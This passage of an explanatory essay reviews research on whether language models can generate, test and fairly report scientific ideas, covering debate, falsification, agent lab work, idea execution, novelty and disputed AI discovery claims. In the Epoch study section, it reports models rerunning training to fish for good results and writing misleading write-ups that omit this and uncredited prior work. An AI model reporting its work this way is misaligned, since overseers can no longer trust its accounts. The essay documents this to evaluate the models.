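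Choi and colleagues tested one open-ended task, summarising news articles, and measured how many words the summaries shared with human-written ones. The scores barely changed over three rounds of debate. This is weak evidence about whether debate improves new claims, because a good summary stays close to a text that every agent can see.

Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, tested something closer to the kind of dialogue at issue here. They had GPT-4o-mini propose, criticise and revise ideas for research on topics such as bias and factual accuracy in language models. Ten arrangements of the dialogue produced 7,000 ideas. They then removed near-duplicates, expanded the remaining ideas into proposals and had GPT-4 compare the proposals in pairs in a tournament. The table shows the results for increasing numbers of rounds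 of criticism and revision. The last column gives the share of the ten top-ranked proposals that came from the longer dialogue when it competed with a one-round dialogue, so 50% means that neither did better in the tournament.

| Rounds of criticism | Ideas that were not near-duplicates | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | Not compared |
| 1 | 77% | Baseline |
| 2 | 80% | 49% |
| 3 | 85% | 52% |
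| 4 | 86% | 48% |

Longer dialogues produced more varied ideas, but GPT-4 did not rate them as better. Longer dialogues produced at most 50% of the top 20 and top 40 ideas. Dialogues with several critics at once did no better, producing between 41% and 50% of the top-ranked ideas. Dialogues whose critic had a specialist persona, such as a physicist, did best, producing 55% of the top ten.

Ueda and colleagues conclude that deeper interaction and more varied agents contribute to more useful ideas. Their figures support the claim about variety much better than the one about quality. GPT-4 judged the proposals, with no human judges, and nobody carried them out. GPT-4's scores may therefore not reflect improvements that an expert would see, or may reflect polish that an expert would ignore. More variety is still useful to a laboratory that wants ideas to test, since near-duplicates waste its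 time, but it doesn't make any one idea more likely to work.

### Drift in long conversations

Benchmark debates usually last a few rounds, and some become less accurate even then. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, Qwen's average accuracy in fully connected debates fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. When a central agent merged the answers, Llama's accuracy on medical questions fell from 69% to 58%. The martingale result predicts that each agent's belief will not change on average, so Llama's decline suggests that the central agent made the answers worse when it combined them.

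Conversations without a fixed question can drift much further. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that when two copies of the model talked freely, most of the conversations had turned to consciousness, gratitude or spiritual unity by the thirtieth turn, though nobody had asked for these subjects. Some ended in emoji or blank messages. Each copy built on the other's last message, so a slight tendency in the model could grow until it dominated the conversation.

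Anthropic's result is not an estimate of how often scientific conversations drift, because a dialogue about a new material has a task to keep it on course. Drift in a scientific conversation could be harder to notice, though. If each speaker builds on the last one's most exciting suggestion, a modest coating may become a self-healing platform for spacecraft over thirty turns, even though no new facts have been added. Restarting the dialogue several times from the original question is an easy way to check for this. A conclusion that appears in only one of ten fresh runs probably depends more on the path of that conversation than on the information the model learned in training, but a conclusion that appears in all ten could still be a shared mistake.

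### Whether models test their own guesses

The limit on closed conversations no longer applies once a model can run tests and get the results. It then matters whether the model runs tests that could prove its claim wrong, and whether it revises the claim when they do.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The model sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that obey a hidden rule. It guesses the rule, proposes another three numbers, learns whether they obey the rule and guesses again, for up to 45 rounds. Suppose the true rule is "any increasing numbers" and the model guesses "numbers that go up by two". The numbers 6, 8, 10 obey both rules, so the likelihood ratio is one and testing them doesn't help the model tell which rule is right. Testing 1, 5, 90 would show that the guess is wrong, because those numbers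 obey only the true rule.

The models mostly chose uninformative tests, which fitted their current guess. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B proposed only about one test that its guess ruled out for every seven that fitted it. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed about two that its guess ruled out for every three that fitted, and it found 73% of the rules, the highest success rate. The lowest was 6%. Models that proposed a larger share of tests their guesses ruled out generally found more rules.

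(A test that fits the guess can sometimes refute it, if the true rule is narrower than the guess. The hidden rules in this experiment were mostly broad, so such tests were less useful than they might be elsewhere.)

Turning on the reasoning mode raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, but a smaller share of the tests it proposed could refute its guess. The higher success rate fits the reply that computation can extract more from what a model already has, while the drop in such tests shows that a model may reason at length without questioning its starting point.

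Jhaveri and colleagues gave models simple instructions based on two techniques from research on people. One asks for an example opposite to the last in some respect, and the other asks for two complementary rules at once. Averaged over both techniques, the success rate of models using a reasoning mode rose from 42% to 56%. Without a reasoning mode, the first technique raised success from about 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%. A critic in a dialogue might therefore help more by proposing a test that the current theory predicts will fail than by listing general concerns about scale and cost. The test must still be run, and in this experiment a program supplied the answer each time.

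Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on transcripts produced with the opposites technique, and the habit partly carried over to mathematics. When the researchers used an answer key to tell Qwen3-8B that its answer was wrong and let it retry up to five times, it eventually solved 60% of a set of competition problems after this training, compared with 33% before. Qwen3-32B improved from 73% to 80%, a gain small enough to be chance. The training made the smaller model better at using feedback from the answer key.

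### What agents do with laboratory results

Number puzzles are simpler than science, where a result can be ambiguous and a model may already know a lot about the subject. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 25,000 runs in eight areas, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Three of the areas were chemistry problems that required some strategy: working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identifying the metal ions in a solution, and planning a synthesis. The others included computer simulation, atomic force microscopy and finding the layout of a hidden electrical circuit.

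In the metal-ion task, an agent could add reagents, heat the solution, spin out solids and perform flame tests. A simulator used thermodynamic data to compute the results. The sample was limited, so a careless agent could use it up before distinguishing the candidate ions. In the hardest version, with 15 or more possible ions, no combination of model and software reached a score of 60%.

The group also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the written records as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and mark how they depended on one another. On 25 records, its labels agreed with human experts' 95.7% of the time. These were the main findings:

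- In 68% of the records, the agent obtained some evidence and went on without using it.
- In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it.
- In 71%, it never updated a belief.
- In 26%, it revised a belief after evidence had refuted it.
- In 7%, it brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis.

The 68% is the share of records with at least one such lapse, not the share of all evidence that the agents ignored. It was highest, at 82%, in routine tasks such as running a simulation, where a skipped result may matter little. It was still 60% in the tasks that depended most on forming and testing hypotheses. Human notebooks contain ignored results too, and the study labelled only the agents' records, so the figures do not show how much worse the agents are than people. The records may also omit reasoning that affected the answer.

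Supplying good examples did not fix the problem. When the group started an agent partway through an earlier successful run, one or two correct steps were enough to help with routine tasks. In the three chemistry tasks, success improved only when the agent received nearly the whole solution. In a statistical analysis, the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding software accounted for 1.5%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around a model cannot by itself repair the model's reasoning. However, they compared only two ways of running a single agent, so the 1.5% does not measure the effect of a panel with a proposer and a critic.

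### When the data change and the answer doesn't

In a newer study, *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, along with the data needed to answer them. They also prepared three other versions of each data set. One was only reshuffled, one lacked the evidence for the right answer, and one pointed to a different answer. They used a statistic fixed in advance to confirm that each edit had worked. The agents ran on three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, and two versions of GPT-5.6.

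Across 18 questions, the Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time with no data. When the supporting evidence was missing, they still earned 77% of the available credit for the original answer. In one run, an agent had to name the gene that identifies a type of cell lining blood vessels. It noticed that the gene PECAM1 was absent from the data but chose it anyway because it was "the only option left".

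This is partly because the test required the agents to pick an option, and one can sometimes find the right one by ruling out the others. The agents reported that the data could not settle the question in only 35% of the runs with missing evidence, and in 84% of those they still gave the original answer. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the credit for unsupported answers fell by more than half, and accuracy on the original data did not fall.

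The reversed data are more revealing because they supported a definite answer. The agents followed them in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Most of the agents that kept it never mentioned that the data contradicted well-established facts, a conflict that might make a biologist distrust the data too. The agents met all three conditions in only 41% of runs: they were correct on the original data, reacted when the evidence disappeared and followed it when it was reversed.

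To find out whether prior knowledge was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions.

| Ten questions about genes | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without data | 87% | 27% |
| Runs that followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Runs that met all three conditions | 39% | 69% |

The agents could analyse the data, since their accuracy on the original version hardly changed when the names were removed. With the real names, their prior knowledge seems to have competed with the data. This offers some hope for new claims, because a model can't remember the measured strength of a material that nobody has made, so it may follow the data as readily as the agents did with coded genes. But few proposals are wholly unfamiliar. A model that has read a thousand papers on the strength of silk may keep its prediction about a silk composite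 even after that prediction fails its first test.

An automated critic may not catch this. Zhang and Li had other models grade the runs, using the original answer as the key. When the data had been reversed, these judges usually scored an agent that ignored the evidence above one that followed it. When instructed to grade whether the answer followed from the data, they usually did the opposite. A critic in a self-generated dialogue could make the same mistake if the dialogue shows which conclusion the proposer favors.

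### Forcing an agent to record its beliefs

Software can require models to write down beliefs they might otherwise leave unstated. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, did this with a system called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. An agent must register each hypothesis with a probability, and it can change that probability only by attaching evidence and explaining the change. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. It can also shelve a hypothesis if it gives a reason, but it cannot delete earlier entries.

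The tasks were to work out which crystal structure a particular simulation program would favor for compounds in three chemical families, and why. In one family, the agent, running on GPT-5.5, proposed that a distortion caused by the metals' electrons explained the pattern. It gave this explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing. A refined version started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. Because of these two failures, the agent searched in a different direction, which led to part of the final rule. The log shows which results caused each change.

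For comparison, Takahara and Mizoguchi ran an agent with the same model and computational tools but an ordinary planning routine. It spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, the agent made an update 78% of the time after recording evidence. Part of this difference arises because the protocol has a command for recording updates, while the planning agent would have had to state them unprompted in its text. Each condition had only three runs, and the study compared how the agents worked without measuring whose conclusions were more often right.

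The protocol also can't make a test severe, because the agent itself decides whether a result is trustworthy enough to count. No hypothesis with an initial confidence above 0.7 was refuted. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have been confident only when it had good reason, or it may have judged the hypotheses it favoured too leniently. They suggest having a separate program or auditor check whether results are trustworthy. The choice of model matters as well. In one run, GPT-4.1 registered three hypotheses and ran calculations but never connected the results to any of the hypotheses.

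A written probability lets outsiders check an agent's confidence against results, which a transcript full of agreement does not. If an agent registered several hundred hypotheses, and about nine in ten of those it rated near 0.9 held up in independent tests, a reader could start to treat its 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right. The final rules for the three families were rated 0.97, 0.96 and 0.90. Each made correct predictions about some compounds that the agent had not examined when it formed the rule, but three rules are far too few to show whether the probabilities are accurate.

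## Whether promising ideas survive being carried out, and whether they are new

An expert can score a research idea in minutes, and most studies of model-written ideas do no further testing. Carrying out the idea takes weeks or months, but it shows whether the score was right. A careful search of earlier work may also show that someone else had the idea first.

### Forty-three ideas carried out

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports the first large controlled test of what happens when researchers carry out a model's ideas. The ideas came from an earlier study in natural-language processing, in which experts rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea without knowing its source. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the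 other 19.

The researchers chose the topics they preferred from a list of seven, which included factual accuracy and bias, and Si and colleagues gave each of them a random idea from those topics. The researchers could change details of the experiments, such as the data sets, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and submitted their code with a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also did not know the ideas' sources, then wrote 181 reviews. The table shows the average scores out of 10 before and after the ideas were carried out. To score effectiveness, the first reviewers had to predict how well a method would work, while the later ones could see the results.

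| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas fell more than the human ideas on all four scores, and each of these differences is statistically significant. On effectiveness, for example, chance would produce a difference this large about three times in a thousand. The model's ideas also had lower final scores on every measure, but none of these gaps is significant when each idea is given one average score. Chance would produce a final effectiveness gap this large about a quarter of the time.

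Arithmetic mostly explains this apparent mismatch. The model's ideas began 1.17 points ahead of the human ideas on effectiveness and finished 0.66 behind, so they fell 1.83 points further. With only 43 ideas, a difference of 1.83 is much easier to distinguish from chance than one of 0.66.

Si and colleagues give another reason, that comparing each idea with itself removes the variation in quality between ideas. But if early and late scores are equally spread out, taking the difference reduces the noise only when their correlation is above 0.5. In this study the correlations were mostly weak, and for excitement about the model's ideas the correlation was moderately negative. The difference was therefore probably detectable mainly because of its size.

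The final gaps in excitement, effectiveness and overall score become significant if one counts all 181 reviews as independent. But four or five reviewers judged each project, all assessing the same idea carried out by the same person. By the formula for correlated answers in the previous section, four reviews with a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.6 independent ones. The analysis by idea is safer, and it supports the conclusion that the model's ideas lost their early lead, but not that they turned out worse than the human ones.

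The fall in scores seems to come from the ideas themselves. Stricter reviewers would have marked down both sets of ideas. The researchers who worked on the model's ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours on average against 113 for the other group, but reviewers judged the two groups' code to be equally good and their projects about equally faithful to the original ideas. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the model's ideas fell only because the study had selected ones whose early scores were high by chance. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish, but only one stopped because of the idea itself, which was too vague to carry out.

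The weak correlation may be the most useful result for a laboratory deciding which ideas are worth the cost of testing. Experts' first impressions were a poor guide to which projects would turn out well. The same doubt applies to the model that Bao's group trained to predict such impressions.

The study covers one field and measures success by reviewers' opinions of short papers. Its ideas came from a model released in 2024. A newer model might propose better ideas, but they could still look better as proposals than after being carried out.

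### Agents that carry out their own ideas

In two tests published in 2026, newer models had to both come up with ideas and run the experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one of them, in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

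By a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. It also slowed training considerably. When the slowdown is accounted for, the part of the method that the rules allowed achieved 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The models' write-ups gave a better impression of the work than the transcripts did. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets random variation make a useless method look good. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points even if the method does nothing. The transcripts showed that both models recognised this problem, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

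Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, although they did little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods behind them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reader who checked every sentence might therefore have found none of them false and still been misled.

Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO, but its description of the method did not mention SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned the attempt after several bad results. Neither model matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

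In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, then had researchers who had written those papers review what it produced. They call this method shadow evaluation. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and web access.

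The agent did all the engineering. It surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

An idea may fail because the agent tested it poorly. Both authors said that the agent's candidate hypotheses resembled their own first approaches, but the agent dropped them after tests on small data sets, some of which it had made up or picked by hand. In the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It finished with more than half of its budget for model use unspent and presented its negative results as substantive findings.

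A negative result from a weak test is poor evidence. The likelihood ratio in favour of "no effect" is

(1 − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − power),

where power is the chance that the test detects an effect that exists. With a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 20%, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. With a power of 90%, it is 9.5. An idea that an agent discards after a test of the first sort is almost as likely to be right as it was before. So the two rejected papers say more about the agent's research than about its original ideas. The study by Si and colleagues is the better test of ideas, because people carried out the human and model proposals under the same rules.

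A second copy of the model also reviewed each draft without seeing the work behind it, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but it listed the most damaging ones among many minor ones. The agent usually responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, and it did not revisit the design of the experiments. A proposer and critic in a self-generated dialogue can fall into the same pattern, adding qualifications to an idea that they should have replaced.

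Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agent had hidden or misrepresented results. The agent began with more appealing claims and dropped them when experiments contradicted them. The findings may differ because Epoch asked for a higher score on fixed measures, which the models could inflate, while the shadow evaluations asked for a paper that reviewers would accept. Readers can't assume that a model that reports its work honestly in one set-up will do so in another.

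Both tests are small. Epoch compared the models with one human invention, and the shadow evaluations covered only two papers, and their reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. But blind review also has problems. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in which two committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

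These results may soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are getting better at work relevant to AI research and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. But open-ended research was still difficult for models in November. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), five models fell below the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research challenges. Each agent had 12 hours and had to devise its own experiments and measures of success.

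### The kinds of idea that models propose

Individual proposals can look reasonable even when the whole collection is lopsided. To test whether this is true of models, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, collected the central ideas of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, and identified four to eight earlier works that probably led to each paper. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked for a new idea.

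Another model sorted every idea by the gap it was meant to fill and the type of method it used. The largest difference was in ideas meant to fill a need to connect separate bodies of work. These made up 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. The human papers more often explained or measured something, or exposed a risk.

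Chen and colleagues also measured how evenly each source spread its ideas over the seven types of gap. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly even spread and 0 means all ideas are of one type, the human papers scored 0.93 and the models scored between 0.55 and 0.76. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human pattern, but more than a third of its ideas would have to change type to match it.

The individual ideas were mostly not superficial. The sorting model flagged about 1% or fewer of the ideas from most models as merely combining earlier work, but it flagged 21% of those from the small model Qwen3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly better than the human ones for naming a specific obstacle and avoiding boilerplate. An expert reading the ideas one at a time might never notice the pattern.

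Part of the gap may come from the design of the task. The prompt told models to find research gaps across the papers they received, which encourages proposals that connect those papers. The human authors had no such prompt and had presumably read much more than eight abstracts. Their ideas had also passed peer review, while the models' ideas had not been filtered. A fairer comparison would give people the same short reading list and instructions.

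But many idea-generating systems resemble this task. The SciAgents program that proposed combining silk with dandelion pigments started with a path between two concepts and prompted for a proposal that joined them. If a model proposes a connection for about half of the reading lists it receives, a proposed connection for any particular list is weak evidence that combining those subjects would be useful.

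Models also rarely propose that there is no effect. Bao and colleagues found this in the 26 they tested, including two research agents that could search the web and so might have found the background that makes a null result interesting.

The likely cause is that models learn from published papers, and scientists publish positive findings more readily than negative ones. Models therefore learn that hypotheses usually assert an effect. If a model proposes an effect in 98% of cases where one exists and in 96% of cases where none does, its proposal has a likelihood ratio of 1.02 and is almost worthless as evidence that the effect is real. A laboratory could get more from the model by asking it for the best case that a treatment does nothing, which it is unlikely to produce without being prompted.

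Bao and colleagues also looked for signs of this habit in 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of papers whose abstracts reported no null findings had been falling, but it rose in both fields after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The rise was stronger in medicine, where AI use is more common. The timing fits the idea that chatbots discourage null claims, but other changes in how scientists worked and wrote over the same years could also explain the rise.

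The two studies together suggest that models cover a narrower range of ideas than scientists do. They don't show that commonly proposed ideas are false, and connecting two fields has often been fruitful. The main drawback is that models leave out some ideas, and researchers who read only the models' proposals will not notice what is missing.

### Borrowing without credit

In the study by Si and colleagues, the novelty score of the model's ideas fell by about a point after researchers carried them out. The methods had not changed, but the second group of reviewers had a full paper to judge and more reason to think about earlier work.

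In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for similarities to existing research in 50 research documents written by language models. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased earlier work, with each step of the method matching a step in an existing paper, or borrowed substantially from it. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed these cases with the earlier papers' authors. The experts found a partial overlap in another 32%. The documents did not credit their sources, and automated plagiarism detectors were poor at catching the borrowing.

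The reviewers' instructions explain much of the contrast with studies that had found model ideas highly novel. A reviewer who only scores novelty relies mostly on memory. If a proposal copies an obscure paper that each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of knowing, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Detectors that compare wording can also miss copying, because a model can describe an old method in new words.

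People also reinvent and borrow ideas, so the 24% figure would be more informative alongside the rate for human proposals that experts had checked just as thoroughly for overlap with earlier work. The model may unintentionally reproduce the structure of a paper from its training data without any record of where it came from, and a critic built on the same model is poorly equipped to recognise the source.

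A proposal borrowed from an earlier paper is less original, but it can be more credible. If the paper reported that the method worked, the claim has experimental support that is missing from the dialogue. Readers who find the paper can use its results, but those who don't may spend months repeating the work.

### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that records which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. He deleted the post after Bloom objected that it was a misrepresentation. "Open" on Bloom's site meant that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions.

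The solutions were correct, and the only error was calling them new. Finding them was still useful, because an old paper may prove a result in passing or describe it in different terms, and a mathematician could spend weeks on a problem without learning that someone had solved it. The announcement presented a successful literature search as mathematical invention by treating one person's list of unanswered questions as a list of problems nobody had solved.

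Models have since solved Erdős problems that really were open. In January 2026, for example, GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's system Aristotle solved problem 728 with a computer-checked proof. The check establishes that the proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to search the literature to find out whether it is new. The 2025 episode therefore doesn't show what current models can prove, but the same mistake about novelty could happen with any of them.

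### The enzyme system

A dispute in September 2026 concerned a harder case, in which the earlier work was unpublished. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the company's new biology group and reported the group's first result. CRISPR is a pattern of repeated sequences in the DNA of some bacteria, and it led to the best-known gene-editing method. Anthropic reported that Claude had found an enzyme system with similar features, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

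About 950 Claude agents searched a large collection of DNA sequences for 21 hours and flagged a pattern of repeats around a known enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent spotted the repeats by eye. Anthropic named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases (ART), but nobody yet knows what it does. A reverse transcriptase copies RNA into DNA, and an array here is a row of repeats.

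Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the pattern. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) adds that Mestre had described the pattern in his unpublished doctoral work.

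Mestre's team had been sharing its research with Claude, and he also worried that Anthropic's team might have learned from those conversations, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times. Anthropic denies this, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Mestre has stopped using Claude anyway.

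These are separate complaints, and the evidence for them differs. Mestre and Anthropic could both be right about priority. Anthropic claimed that nobody had catalogued the pattern before, which would be true even if it had been described, but only in unpublished work. No literature search, by a person or a model, could have found it there. Dated notes and drafts could show when the Copenhagen team first saw the repeats.

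Whether Claude drew on the team's conversations is harder to settle. The match between the two findings is weak evidence of copying, because the repeats are really in the viral DNA and two groups that looked in the same place would find the same thing. Knowing why the agents singled out this pattern from all the others in the collection would be more revealing. One test would be to repeat the search several times with a model whose training ended before Mestre's conversations began. If that model also flagged the repeats, the agents could have found them without his help. If it never did, copying would seem more likely, although the model might also have failed because it was less capable. Outsiders can't inspect Claude's training data, so for now they have to rely on Anthropic's account.

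This uncertainty affects what we can conclude from the case about Claude's ability. If the agents found the pattern from the sequences alone, the search is evidence that they can notice unusual features in data they have not seen discussed. It is much weaker evidence that they could make another such discovery if something in their training pointed them to the enzyme. Either way, anyone with the sequences can check that the repeats exist.

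Biologists also objected to the word "discovery". *Media Monitor* describes a widely shared post that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly later endorsed. In it, a biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes when someone works out what the cluster does. MIT Technology Review similarly questioned the way AI companies credit their systems with discoveries instead of presenting them as tools, like microscopes.

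*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) calls the work a major advance because the AI made the find mostly on its own, even though its usefulness is unclear. Anthropic points out that CRISPR, too, began with someone noticing an unusual repeat. Researchers first reported those repeats in 1987. Experiments showed 20 years later that they form part of a bacterial immune system, and the gene-editing method came five years after that. The first observation was necessary, but most odd repeats have not led to anything comparable.

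Claude agents picked out a pattern of repeats beside a known enzyme, and human scientists do all of the laboratory work that follows. People can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether to call the finding a "discovery". Some biologists reserve that word for an explanation of function. The laboratory work may provide one by showing what the system is for, but it would not settle who saw the pattern first.

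## How claims about materials, foods and mathematics are checked

Most proposals from a self-generated dialogue need rewriting before anyone can test them. SciAgents predicted that the silk and dandelion composite would have a tensile strength of "up to" 1.5 gigapascals, so no lower measurement could contradict the prediction. A testable version might be that twenty fibres with the pigment will be at least 20% stronger, on average, than twenty fibres from the same batch of silk without it. A difference of only 5% would contradict this claim. It also fixes the comparison and the number of fibres in advance, so nobody can choose them later to suit the result.

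The next step is to search for earlier work, which takes hours or days instead of months. Someone may have already made the material, or tried and failed. A good search uses the dialogue's own terms, other names earlier researchers might have used, and descriptions of what the material does. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that an idea is new, because the earlier work may be unpublished, as in the enzyme case.

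### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 suggestions, ten of which are true. If the test has a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, eight of the true suggestions pass, along with about 50 of the 990 false ones. Only 14% of the suggestions that pass are true. A second, independent test with the same error rates raises the share to about 72%.

| Stage | True suggestions left | False suggestions left | Share true |
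|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After one test | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| After two tests | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| After three tests | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

Each pass has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 5, or 16. That is far stronger evidence than a dialogue is likely to provide, but one pass is still not enough when true suggestions are this rare.

The second test helps this much only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose 40 of the 50 false passes happened because an impurity in the starting powder imitated the effect. A second test on the same samples would pass those 40 again, and the share of true suggestions would stay at about 14%. Using a different method and a fresh sample makes shared errors less likely. Having the model review its own suggestions adds little.

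Laboratories can save a lot of money by running the cheap test first and the expensive test only on suggestions that pass. If the tests cost $100 and $10,000 per suggestion, this costs about $675,000, compared with $10 million for running the expensive test on every suggestion. However, two of the ten true suggestions fail the cheap test, and the laboratory will probably never look at them again.

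### From a formula to a measured material

A search for earlier work on an inorganic material usually starts with databases. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database has about 200,000 entries, and the Materials Project adds computed data on known and predicted compounds. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a gap that affects many machine predictions. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because the usual calculations need a definite element at every position. In a disordered crystal, different elements share one set of positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in sodium chloride with some potassium mixed in. A search can therefore fail to connect an ordered prediction with a disordered material that chemists have known for decades.

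Researchers then compute whether the material would be stable. A compound can break up into other compounds if that lowers the total energy, so they compare its energy with that of known alternatives. For each composition, the convex hull gives the lowest energy that any known compound, or mixture of known compounds, can reach. A candidate's energy above the hull is how far its energy exceeds that minimum.

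Suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, whose energy is 1.0 electronvolts per atom below that of the separate elements. Three atoms of A and one of B could form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of pure A, with an average energy 0.5 electronvolts per atom below that of the separate elements. If a calculation puts the proposed compound A₃B at 0.45 below, A₃B is 0.05 electronvolts per atom above the hull.

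A low energy above the hull does not prove that anyone can make the compound. The hull includes only competing materials that someone has entered, and adding a missing one can make a candidate look less stable but never more. The standard calculations also leave out temperature. A value above zero doesn't rule a compound out either. Graphite has a lower energy than diamond, which puts diamond slightly above the hull, but diamond lasts indefinitely at room temperature.

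These calculations are too slow to run on very long lists. Cheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-driven materials design* that researchers often screen candidates with faster machine-learning approximations and save the slower calculations for the finalists. Only a small fraction of candidates have the properties researchers want, so the base rate is low, as in the example of 1,000 suggestions.

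Synthesis is much slower. Basita Das, a materials scientist at MIT, told Helix that a chemist can produce one or two materials in five years. A failed synthesis may only mean that the chemist chose the wrong temperature or starting powders, and one that appears to succeed may have produced something other than the target.

Chemists commonly use X-ray diffraction to identify the powder. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at particular angles, which produces a pattern of peaks. In Rietveld refinement, software adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. But different structures can produce nearly the same pattern. Tin and antimony, for example, have 50 and 51 electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost identically. Leeman and colleagues therefore want chemists to check whether known compounds, leftover ingredients or contaminants could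 also explain the pattern. Chemists who look only for a match with the target make the same mistake that language models made in the number-rule experiments.

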